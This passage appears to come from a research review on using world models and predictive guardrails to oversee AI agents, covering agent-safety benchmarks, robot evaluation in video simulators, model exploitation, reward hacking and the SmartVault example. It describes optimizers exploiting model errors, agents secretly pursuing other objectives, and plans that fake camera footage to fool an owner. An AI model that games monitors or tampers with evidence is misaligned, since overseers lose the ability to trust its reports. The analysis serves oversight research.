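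In a separate test, the guardrails labeled individual steps from recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. Each benchmark's rules came from the paper that introduced it, so the results also depend on an overseer already knowing what to forbid. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

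In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested SafePred against their own guardrail and got much weaker results. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds over many steps, SafePred raised an alarm in 37% of the unsafe runs and 44% of the safe ones. Each check took 7 to 19 seconds, depending on the benchmark. DreamGuard reduces this to about 25 milliseconds by replacing the written forecast with a small recurrent network, which keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of the run and predicts the next summary and its risk.

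DreamGuard raised alarms in 96% of the unsafe SafetyDrift runs and 4% of the safe ones, but it had trained on other runs from the same benchmark. On AgentDojo, which it had not trained on, it raised alarms in 29% of the safe runs. A person also cannot read its forecast and disagree with it, which is a drawback for oversight.

### Optional and enforced forecasts

A guardrail like SafePred does several things at once. It forecasts, blocks, explains and makes the agent plan again, so a better safety score doesn't show which of these helped. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tried to separate them. They used SafePred's way of forecasting and compared three conditions:

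- **No prediction.** The agent acts under the environment's ordinary permissions and restrictions.
- **Optional prediction.** The agent may request a forecast for an action it is considering, and then keep the action or change it.
- **Enforced prediction.** The guardrail checks every eligible action and blocks those it considers too risky. The agent must then propose another, which the guardrail checks again.

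Four language models served as agents, and in the main experiment each also made its own forecasts. The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, where agents do office work such as filing a compliance report, with limits on the tools, files and information they may use. Its safety adherence score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when an agent breaks those limits. Its completion score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

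| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: enforced | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

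Enforcement made all four agents safer on these tasks, but the gain ranged from under 3 points for Gemini to 10 for GLM. GLM's task completion also fell by more than 8 points. Optional forecasts lowered safety for Qwen and GLM but raised it for GPT-5.6-Terra, whose task completion fell by 6.5 points.

Enforcement did worse in the other environment, IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. Zhao and colleagues measured how often an agent finished its task and demonstrably passed the safety checks. Compared with no prediction, enforcement raised this rate from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini, but lowered it from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM and slightly for the other two agents.

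Enforcement also increased the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). On the digital tasks, the average rose from about 135,000 tokens per task to 850,000, a factor of 6.3. On the household tasks, it roughly tripled.

The results may be mixed because a model checking its own plans misses the same problems it missed when making them. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept Qwen3.5-27B as the agent and had other models make the forecasts. With Gemini-3.7-Flash as the predictor, enforcement raised safety from 78.8 to 81.5 and lowered completion from 84.1 to 83.0. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, safety rose from 77.4 to 81.1 and completion fell from 84.8 to 82.3. Optional forecasts again lowered safety, by 5.9 points with Gemini and 4.8 points with DeepSeek.

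Using an outside predictor therefore worked no better than using Qwen's own forecasts, which had raised safety by 8.3 points. Small differences here may be due to chance, since the three comparisons had separate baselines without prediction, and these ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 even though Qwen was the agent in all of them.

The optional condition failed partly because agents rarely requested forecasts and used them poorly. On the digital tasks, they requested forecasts in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their next action after a forecast about 90% of the time, but the recorded rate of corrections from an unsafe action to a safe one was between 0 and 20%. On the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a forecast.

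Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) found something similar with nine models that process images and text, in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. On their game, navigation and robot tasks, the "world model" was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. Most of the agents still did slightly worse on average when they had access to it. Qian and colleagues attributed this to the agents' trouble deciding when to simulate, interpreting the results and acting on them.

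### Missed risks and distant steps

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately from the agents' decisions. Seven models read recorded runs up to a certain point and predicted whether a particular upcoming action would break a safety rule and, if so, which rule. The *horizon* is how many actions ahead the prediction reaches, where horizon 1 is the action the agent was about to take. Horizons went up to six on the digital tasks and three on the household tasks.

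Many predictors had high accuracy but missed a large share of the real risks. This can happen because most actions are harmless. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recorded actions are risky, and that a predictor flags 10 of those and nothing else. Its accuracy and its recall, the share of real risks it catches, are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{10 + 950}{1000} = 96\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{10}{50} = 20\%.$$

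Only 5% of cases call for an alarm, so a predictor that never raised one would still be 95% accurate. Zhao and colleagues found that some less accurate models had steadier recall than more accurate ones. An overseer who chose a predictor by its accuracy could therefore choose the wrong one.

Recall dropped sharply for several models after the first action, often while accuracy barely changed. Some models recovered at later steps. Long forecasts are difficult partly because errors build up. The test also compared each forecast with what the agent actually did, so the models had to predict the agent's later choices as well as their effects.

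On the household tasks, the predictor most often scored high on accuracy yet missed risks when it had only general safety advice or rules extracted from other tasks. This is a problem for an overseer who wants forecasts to reveal dangers that nobody has thought to write a rule about.

### Safety gains from corrupted forecasts

If forecasts make agents safer because of their content, ruining the content should remove the safety gain. Zhao and colleagues tested this under enforced prediction on the digital tasks. In four versions, the guardrail kept its original judgment of each action, but the explanation sent to the agent was missing, unrelated, garbled or replaced with filler. In the fifth, they inverted the whole forecast, so that the guardrail treated actions it had predicted to be safe as risky, and vice versa.

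With unrelated text as the explanation, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM showed the same pattern. For these two agents, a block without a useful reason was enough to produce the safety gain, and the explanation mainly helped them finish the task. Gemini's safety and completion scores, however, both fell when the explanation was missing, unrelated or garbled.

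One of SafePred's own tests fits the pattern for Qwen and GLM. When Chen and colleagues removed the explanation of the risk, the agent still obeyed the rules in all 44 long-term tasks but completed only 15.9% of them, fewer than it completed with no guardrail.

With inverted forecasts, Qwen scored 90.1 for safety, higher than with the real ones, and 13.7 for completion. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. This is probably because most proposed actions are harmless, so an inverted guardrail blocks nearly everything, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules.

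A higher safety score is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail correctly predicts consequences. One test would be to compare it with a guardrail that blocks the same share of actions at random. If both get the same safety and completion scores, the forecasts have not improved either score.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the forecast with the action's real result, which they obtained by running the action in a separate copy of the environment. This raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion score from 88.2 to 89.7, so better forecasts would have helped this agent. Qwen scored 84.7 for safety and 78.3 for completion, slightly worse than with ordinary forecasts. Both agents still committed violations, even though the guardrail received accurate information about each action it checked.

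In one household run, the guardrail stopped an agent from pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip and advised switching the strip off. The simulator did not allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. The strip was still on, but this time the predictor rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, because it predicted that careful pouring would make the hazard manageable. The agent poured, and the run failed both its safety check and its task.

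### One action or a whole objective

The systems so far check the next action. The overseer in Colognese's proposal has to evaluate an objective, which may take thousands of actions to achieve. A guardrail that looks far enough ahead might seem to do both, but the outcome of one action depends on what the agent does afterwards. If $s$ is the situation, $a_1$ the proposed action and $a_2, a_3, \ldots$ the later ones, the probability of an outcome $o$ is

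$$P(o \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2, a_3, \ldots} P(a_2, a_3, \ldots \mid s, a_1)\; P(o \mid s, a_1, a_2, a_3, \ldots).$$

A long-term forecast depends on how the agent will behave and how the world will respond. The agent's behavior depends on its objective. SafePred's predictor takes the user's task and the agent's plan as input, and Chen and colleagues limit their method to agents that are not malicious. If an agent were secretly pursuing a different objective, the forecast could be wrong until the agent's actions revealed that objective.

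Lin and colleagues give an example of how this could happen gradually. An agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, and only the last one exposes confidential data. A guardrail that checks each step in isolation may miss the exposure. An overseer who knew from the start that the objective was to publish the file could reject that objective before the first step.

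When the agent itself runs inside a world model, it chooses its own later actions, so nobody has to guess them. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), treats this as a separate use of world models from planning. It argues that the evaluation's value depends on whether the evaluator is independent enough of the system under test and whether the simulated situations cover the ones that system will meet.

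### Robot policies in video models

Researchers have tested this approach most thoroughly on robots. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings and ran the company's robot policies inside it. The video model takes the current view from four cameras and a series of planned arm positions, and generates what the cameras would show. The policy then plans its next movements from the generated images, and the cycle repeats.

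The team compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting a brown bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people marked each eight-second video as a success or a failure. The simulation ranked the policies accurately. Its success rates were consistently lower than the real ones but correlated strongly and linearly with them. Across all its experiments, the team ran more than 1,600 real trials.

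They then used an image editor to change the scenes, adding a colored cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. They recreated these scenes with real objects to check the predictions. For the policy that had done best on the ordinary scenes, the simulation correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the new objects most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86.

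The videos also showed why the policy failed, which an overseer could not have learned from a success rate. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a banana instead, and it often reached for a familiar object when the instruction named an unfamiliar one.

To look for hazards, the team generated scenes in which the danger depended on how the robot carried out the request. They left out plainly unsafe requests, since a simple filter could catch those. In one simulated scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it, which could break the screen. When the team set up both scenes with real props, the policy behaved in the same unsafe way.

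These examples show that a video model can reveal hazards before anyone is at risk. But the team did not report how many hazards the simulation missed, or how many of its predicted hazards did not occur in reality. The simulation also had trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the robot was handling another.

Later studies replaced the human scorers with models. In *RoboWorld* (2026), GPT-4o judged simulated runs of eight policies, and the resulting ranking closely matched a leaderboard based on real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge 540 simulated runs of six policies, and the estimated success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.983. That study's world model received each policy's actions in advance, so it did not have to produce images that the policy would react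 to correctly.

The choice of video model makes a large difference. *BWM* (2026) compared six models on the same five policies and found correlations with a standard physics simulator ranging from 0.48 to 0.99. In *GigaWorld-1* (2026), Ma, Wang and colleagues used 324,000 simulated segments to study what makes a video model a good evaluator. They conclude that following the robot's actions faithfully over a long run matters more than realistic images.

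A high correlation can also hide errors in the success rates themselves. The video models that *DreamTrue* (2026) used for comparison often showed the robot completing a task after a grasp that had failed. The line fitted to their predictions was

$$\text{predicted success rate} = 0.919 \times \text{true success rate} + 0.087,$$

so a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed almost 9% of the time. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that both of its world models made tasks look easier than they were. Other models err in the opposite direction, as Veo did. A fine-tuned video model that *PrimeSim* (2026) used as a reference underestimated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 percentage points.

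Developers who only want to know which of two policies is better can tolerate an error that shifts both scores equally, but an overseer deciding whether to run a policy at all needs to know how often and in what ways it fails. *PlayWorld* (2026) found that the frequencies of different kinds of failure broadly agreed between simulated and real runs, and that the correlation for success rates was 0.88.

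Checking for rare harms requires far more runs than these studies used. Even in a perfect simulator, 80 independent runs without a harmful event would rule out only harm rates above about 3.7% per run, with 95% confidence. To rule out rates above one in a thousand, an overseer would need about 3,000 runs without harm, all in situations like those the robot will meet.

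## Wrong predictions and how optimization finds them

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to survive a level of the video game Doom by having it practice only in a learned imitation of the game before it entered the real one. Monsters across the room shoot fireballs, which the agent must dodge. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the level.

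The world model learned from 10,000 games of random play. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers. Another took the agent's action and predicted a probability distribution over the next 64 numbers, as well as whether the agent would die. The agent was a single layer with 1,088 weights. An evolutionary search looked for the weights that kept the agent alive longest in the world model's simulation of the game.

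In early experiments, the search found movements that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all in some games. In others, the agent moved in a way that put out fireballs as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. According to Ha and Schmidhuber, such a policy usually visits situations unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. Their agent also received the prediction network's internal state as input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This made it easier for the search to find ways of manipulating that state.

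They made the tricks harder to find by adding randomness. A "temperature" setting controls how randomly the model picks the next frame from its predicted distribution. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent at each of five settings and then tested it in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Average imagined score | Average real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
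| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the two agents with nearly perfect imagined scores did slightly worse than random play. At a temperature of 1.15, the imitation was harder than the game, and the agent scored higher in the real game than in the imitation. An overseer who chose among the five agents by imagined score would have picked the one that did worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by playing the real game, which an overseer wants to avoid doing.

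The optimizer didn't need a clever search to find the failure at 0.10, because almost any policy would have scored well. With so little randomness, the model never moved from a future without fireballs to one with them, so the monsters never shot, no matter what the agent did. The earlier agent is a better example of model exploitation, because it gained its score through particular movements that the model got wrong.

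### Why the best-looking prediction is too high

Choosing the plan with the highest predicted value produces overestimates even if the predictor has no bias. Suppose that three plans are all worth zero, and that the predictor's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the chosen plan will be worth 0.85 less than predicted on average. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

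With $N$ equally good plans and normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected overestimate is

$$\sigma\, m_N,$$

where $m_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for 3 plans, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) relates the same formula to auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. In classroom auctions of a jar worth 8 dollars, the winning bid averaged 10.01 dollars. In another experiment, groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some.

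Corrected figures from Smith and Winkler (2007) show that the effect is smaller when the plans differ a lot in true value. If one plan is far better than the rest, the optimizer usually chooses it for its true value, and the error in its prediction has little influence on the choice.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting every estimate with what is already known about plans of that kind, which they call "disciplined skepticism". If such plans are worth $\mu$ on average, with variance $s^2$, the adjusted value of an estimate $x$ is

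$$\mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2}\,(x - \mu).$$

With $\mu = 0$ and $s = 1$, a plan with an estimate of 2 and an error of $\sigma = 0.5$ is adjusted to 1.6. A plan with an estimate of 3 and an error of $\sigma = 2$ drops to 0.6, so the adjustment reverses the choice. Without the adjustment, as *Decision System Engineering* notes, a fixed bar on raw scores lets through too many candidates, and worse ones, from the group with noisier estimates. An overseer who approved every objective with a high enough predicted score would tend to approve the ones whose predictions were least reliable.

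This error also affects the overseer more than the optimizer. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies how companies pick the best of several tested options, separates the goal of choosing well from the goal of predicting how the chosen option will perform. An optimizer can still choose the best plan when estimates are inflated, but an overseer deciding whether to allow a plan at all needs to know how good its outcome will be.

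Learned world models add a further problem because their errors tend to recur. If a model wrongly predicts that a fireball will go out after a certain movement, it will tend to make the same mistake again, and a search can build a whole policy on it. A second predictor with unrelated mistakes would give a fairer estimate of the winning plan, since the plan was not selected for exploiting those mistakes. An overseer who uses the optimizer's own predictor gets the same estimate that selection has inflated.

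This also limits what we can learn about optimizers from the robot studies. The Veo simulator ranked robot policies well, but nobody had trained those policies to score well in it. Wang and colleagues write that a policy trained in a world model can keep the model's biases after deployment, when it no longer uses the model.

### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives model exploitation a formal definition. A transition model $T$ gives the probability of each next state after each action. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ would earn on average if the world followed $T$. Two transition models $T$ and $T'$ are *exploitable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

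$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

If $T$ is the real world and $T'$ is the learned model, $\pi$ is the better policy in the real world, but $\pi'$ scores higher in the learned model. In Doom, $\pi$ could be dodging fireballs and $\pi'$ could be the movements that extinguish them.

The main result is that, on a rich enough set of policies, every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent models is exploitable. A model is *trivial* if every policy earns the same reward in it, which was nearly true of the Doom model at the lowest temperature. Two models are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order.

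A set is rich enough if it contains some policy and all the policies that differ from it only by small changes in their action probabilities. Examples include the set of all policies that use fixed action probabilities in each state, the set of policies within any given margin of the best one, and the set of nearly deterministic policies. Restricting the optimizer to good policies or to nearly deterministic ones therefore doesn't remove the problem.

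The theorem does more than restate the definition. Two different rankings must disagree somewhere, but they could disagree only about ties. A crude model might rate two policies as equal when one is really better, yet never prefer the worse one, and an overseer could work with a model like that. The theorem rules out such models on rich policy sets.

The proof looks at gradients. At any policy, the gradient of $J$ is the change in action probabilities that raises $J$ fastest. Suppose that there are only two directions of change, and that the gradient is $(1, 0)$ in the learned model and $(0.9, 0.1)$ in reality. These are close. Now change the policy in the direction $(1, -10)$. The learned model's value rises at a rate of $1$, and the real value changes at a rate of

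$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-10) = -0.1.$$

Wherever the gradients of $J$ under the true and learned models point in different directions, there is a line through the current policy along which one value of $J$ rises and the other falls. A small step forward and a small step backward along this line give two policies that the learned model ranks in the wrong order. If the gradients point the same way throughout some small region, they agree for all policies because $J$ is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the models are equivalent.

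The same example shows why the theorem is less alarming than its title. Training that follows the learned model's gradient moves the policy in the direction $(1, 0)$, which raises the real value at a rate of 0.9. A reversed pair exists nearby, but the training doesn't move along the line that connects its two policies. The theorem proves that a reversal exists, but it gives no lower limit on the reversal's size and doesn't show that any training method will find it.

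### Wrong predictions and wrong rewards

The definition adapts Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of *reward hacking*. Theirs compares two reward functions in the same world, while the one in the paper on world models compares two worlds under the same reward function. Reward hacking involves a wrong objective and can occur even when the predictions are perfect.

In Rahtz and colleagues' game, the agents that pushed the red blocks apart did earn a high reward, and an accurate simulation would have shown the apples uneaten. In Doom, the objective of staying alive was fine, but the simulation wrongly predicted that the agent would survive. Judging predicted outcomes can protect an overseer against a flawed objective, but it gives little protection against a false prediction, because the overseer sees only the predicted outcome, which looks good.

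*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that the two problems are not interchangeable. Any exploitable pair of world models can be used to construct a pair of reward functions that rank two policies in opposite orders, but the reverse construction is not always possible. For example, if the reward depends only on which button the agent presses, a model can be wrong about everything that happens next without changing the value of any policy whose choices don't depend on the agent's surroundings.

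The theorem does not cover a short, fixed list of policies, which is what an overseer comparing a few candidates would have. Under mild conditions, any such list allows a substitute reward that differs from the original but never reverses its ranking of the policies. The paper finds no equivalent guarantee for world models. In its counterexample, every world model ranks a task's three policies in the same order. That would be harmless in practice, so the question remains open for short lists.

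### How far ahead a model is safe

A reversal matters to an overseer mainly if it is large. The paper therefore calls two models *ε-exploitable* if they disagree about some pair of policies and each prefers its own favorite by more than $\varepsilon$. It then derives a *safe horizon* within which this cannot happen. For rewards between 0 and 1,

$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1 + \varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1 - \varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

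Here $\delta$ is the learned model's largest error, measured as the largest difference, across all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models give to any one set of next states. The guarantee holds if the *effective horizon* $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most $H$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the effective horizon is 10 steps.

If $\varepsilon = 1$, the most a policy can earn in a single step, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. An error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. Making the horizon about ten times as long therefore requires an error a hundred times smaller.

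The proof includes a case that reaches this limit exactly. One state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other gives no reward and has no exit. In the rewarding state, one action always stays there, while the other leads to the unrewarding state with probability 0.01. The learned model swaps the two actions. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe action is worth 11 and the risky one 10, so following the model reduces the value by 1. At a horizon of 101, the same error reduces the value from 101 to 50.5.

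The formula is hard to apply because $\delta$ is the worst error anywhere, including in situations that no one has recorded. A low average error on test data does not bound it, just as language-model guardrails with high accuracy still missed risks. For example, a maze model might predict every move correctly except one, where it lets the agent walk through a wall. That single error makes $\delta$ equal to 1, and the safe horizon for $\varepsilon = 1$ is then 2 steps. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions, and the continuous case is left to later work.

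### Whether training finds the errors

Exploitation doesn't always happen. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for a planner that optimizes its actions inside a learned model. The differences were small on a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, with three training runs and ten test episodes per run. The paper attributes this to the planner looking only a short way ahead and planning again after every step, which gives errors little time to build up.

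Robot policies trained in video models have done worse. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *WoVR*) trained policies in a model that generates what a robot's camera would show, then tested them in LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator that served as the real environment. The success rate in the generated videos could keep rising while the success rate in LIBERO lagged behind. In one illustration, the video shows a successful grasp where the actual robot fails. They attribute the gap to errors that grow as the model builds on its own frames, and to the policy drifting from the behavior the model learned from.

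An overseer would like to know in advance which of these cases applies. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) tried to find out for a simulated moon lander in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*. At best, a policy trained inside a world model averaged 189.5 points, compared with 183.7 for the best policy trained by ordinary trial and error, and it needed about 65 times fewer real steps.

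But planning with the learned model collapsed in some training runs and not in others, even though the data and settings were identical. Smolyanskiy and Shock screened 108 measurements that required only the model and the recorded data. None predicted the collapse better than chance under their test, and the most promising one failed on new runs. The result comes from one small environment, but an overseer would also have only the model and recorded data before a first deployment.

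### Penalties for uncertainty

The usual defense is pessimism. Sim-OPRL, the method for learning from existing records, is an example, because it penalizes actions on which its *ensemble* of separately trained world models disagrees. If $U(s,a)$ is the standard deviation of the models' predictions for action $a$ in state $s$, the optimizer can maximize

$$r(s,a) - \lambda\, U(s,a)$$

instead of the predicted reward $r$ alone, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. Some methods stop the simulation when $U$ passes a threshold.

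*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows how pessimism can keep an agent from finding a better option. In its example, an agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines but has data only on the first, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's uncertainty is about ten times larger for the second machine. If the penalty for uncertainty is strong enough, the agent never plays the second machine, however good it is. An agent that averages over the ensemble's predictions tries the second machine briefly and keeps whichever is better. It gains a lot if the second machine is better, and the brief trial loses only a little if it is worse.

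For a slot machine, the second agent is clearly better. But if the unfamiliar action could disable the off switch, an overseer would not want the agent to learn by trying it, and accepting the lost reward would be reasonable.

It is also unclear how much of these penalties' success comes from preventing model exploitation. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true one and changed nothing else. This removed all uncertainty, so the penalties fell to zero. The methods then failed completely on most tasks, although they should have worked at least as well as before.

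The estimated values exploded because training simulated only a few steps at a time, starting from recorded states, and used a learned estimate for the value of everything afterwards. Some states are reachable only on the last simulated step. Training uses the estimated values of those states but never corrects them, and the optimizer steers toward the most overestimated ones. Wrong rewards in the simulation could explain the explosion only if they were around 100 million, but they stayed below 10.

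Optimization had found errors even though every predicted step was correct. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties had mostly been suppressing this second problem by accident. Good benchmark results for pessimistic methods are therefore weak evidence that these methods protect against false predictions.

Ni and colleagues respond by simulating further. If the simulation runs for $k$ steps, the value of a plan is

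$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j\, \hat{r}_{j+1} + \gamma^k\, \hat{Q}_k,$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the predicted reward at each step and $\hat{Q}_k$ is the estimated value of everything after step $k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate has a weight of 0.90 after 10 steps and less than 0.01 after 500. Their method, NEUBAY, routinely simulates 64 to 512 steps and stops early where the ensemble disagrees too much. On 33 standard datasets, it did about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, and it set new records on seven.

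This is consistent with the safe-horizon theorem, whose horizon measures how much the distant future counts in the objective. The number of simulated steps is a separate choice. If an overseer is worried about a harm 500 steps away, ending the simulation after ten steps doesn't help, because something still has to estimate the remaining 490.

A penalty can also come from a model trained to recognize bad predictions. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared generated robot videos with recordings of what actually happened, and trained a network to give each clip an unreliability score $h$ between 0 and 1. They then multiplied the clip's reward by $1 - \alpha h$, where $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. In LIBERO, training in the video model raised the average success rate from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for a version of WoVR without its data updates. On a real robot,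 successes rose from 27 to 32 out of 40 attempts.

Chen and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each of three groups of tasks by comparing results, and the best value was 0.3 for two groups and 1 for the third. False successes get through if the penalty is too weak, and useful practice is lost if it is too strong. An overseer who cannot test the policy in reality has no obvious way to set $\alpha$.

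### Fresh data from the new policy

For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber already suggested the more direct remedy of alternating between training the agent and using it to collect new data. The new data come from the places the agent now visits, including those where it has learned to rely on a mistake in the model.

Jiang and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained a video model on 1,500 recordings of the original policy and trained a new policy inside it. They then compared two ways of adding 1,000 more recordings:

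| Training data for the video model | Average success on two groups of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1,500 recordings of the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 recordings of the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 of the original policy and 1,000 of the updated one | 82.5% |

The same amount of data helped about four times as much when it came from the updated policy. After the update, the success rate in the generated videos also matched the one in LIBERO more closely. It also helped to start some simulations just before the difficult part of a task, where the original policy tended to fail. Without this, the average was 79.7%. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) uses a similar cycle and emphasizes near misses, in which the robot fails because of a small error in its movement.

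For robots that pick up bread and bananas, this is probably the best remedy available. It fits the overseer's problem less well, because finding the wrong predictions requires running the updated policy in reality, and the overseer wanted the predictions in order to decide whether to run it. Limited trials can help if the early part of a plan is harmless and reveals the same errors as the later part, but a model's mistake about an irreversible step may show up only when the agent takes that step.

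### Repair from human judgments of realism

People can often see that a prediction is impossible without knowing how to do the task. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, use such judgments to correct the world model itself. A person compares two short simulated sequences and picks the more realistic one. For a sequence $\sigma$ of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, let

$$\ell(\sigma) = \sum_t \log \hat{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

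be its log-probability under the learned model $\hat{T}$. The method treats the probability that the person prefers $\sigma^0$ to $\sigma^1$ as

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\ell(\sigma^0) - \ell(\sigma^1)\right)}},$$

and adjusts $\hat{T}$ to fit the answers. This makes realistic sequences more probable in the model and impossible ones less so.

The question to raters has to be whether a predicted outcome is realistic, because asking whether the agent succeeded can make things worse. Suppose one simulated agent walks around a wall to its goal in seven steps and another passes through the wall in three. Someone who judges only the result may prefer the second, and a reward model trained on that answer would encourage the exploit. ReQueST's raters labeled behavior as good or unsafe and had no separate way to report that a clip showed something impossible.

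A model learning this way from nothing needed about a million comparisons to reach an error comparable to that of ordinary training on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and collects comparisons mostly at states where an ensemble's predictions differ. With 1,600 comparisons, it raised the share of correctly predicted moves in 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, while comparisons at randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. In 20-by-20 mazes, RENEW raised the share from 87.9% to 94.9%. In the puzzle game Sokoban, RENEW made the model more accurate, while comparisons at random states made it less accurate.

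These results come from a program that knew the true rules and always answered correctly, so how well the method works with people is still unknown. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors and uncertainty but did not test whether an optimizer could still exploit the repaired model. The safe-horizon formula does not rule this out. In a maze where every move has one definite result, if the model's top prediction is wrong for even one move, then $\delta$ is at least 0.5 and the safe horizon for $\varepsilon = 1$ is less than 2.5 steps.

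The method is meant to catch obvious violations, such as objects that vanish or pass through walls. It could have caught the Doom agent's fireballs going out, since a viewer who knows the game would notice. But a false prediction that a new drug has no side effects, or that a repaired server will keep running, doesn't break any law of physics that a viewer could check by eye.

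## Accurate predictions that leave out what matters

Model exploitation depends on a predictor that gets something wrong. But even if everything the predictor shows will come true, an overseer who relies on it could still approve a disaster, because it may not show the fact that matters. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this problem in their 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center with an imaginary security system called the SmartVault.

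### A diamond on camera

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. Its sensors and moving parts can stop very sophisticated thieves, but they are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose footage it expects people to rate highest.

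The owner can follow some of the simpler action sequences, but not the complicated ones. One complicated sequence might trap a thief. Another might let the thief take the diamond, then put a convincing fake on the pedestal or make the camera show an old picture of the room. The predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond in each case.

In Rahtz and colleagues' game, raters could see an agent tampering with the red blocks and mark it as unsafe. But the SmartVault's owner sees only what the camera records, so tampering with the camera removes the evidence of tampering.

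Colognese's video of forced smiles can likewise show every smile accurately and still leave out the coercion. Christiano and colleagues list other ways footage of people living normal lives could mislead. The recording may not come from the camera, or the camera may point at a moving picture. The people may be automata or trained actors, or tiny computers may control some of their neurons.

All these alternatives require extra work. A moving picture could show almost anything, so it shows people going about their normal business only if someone makes sure it does. Deceptive footage of this kind is therefore unlikely to arise by accident, but a system that chooses plans based on their predicted footage may choose one that includes the extra work.

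### Two plans with the same footage

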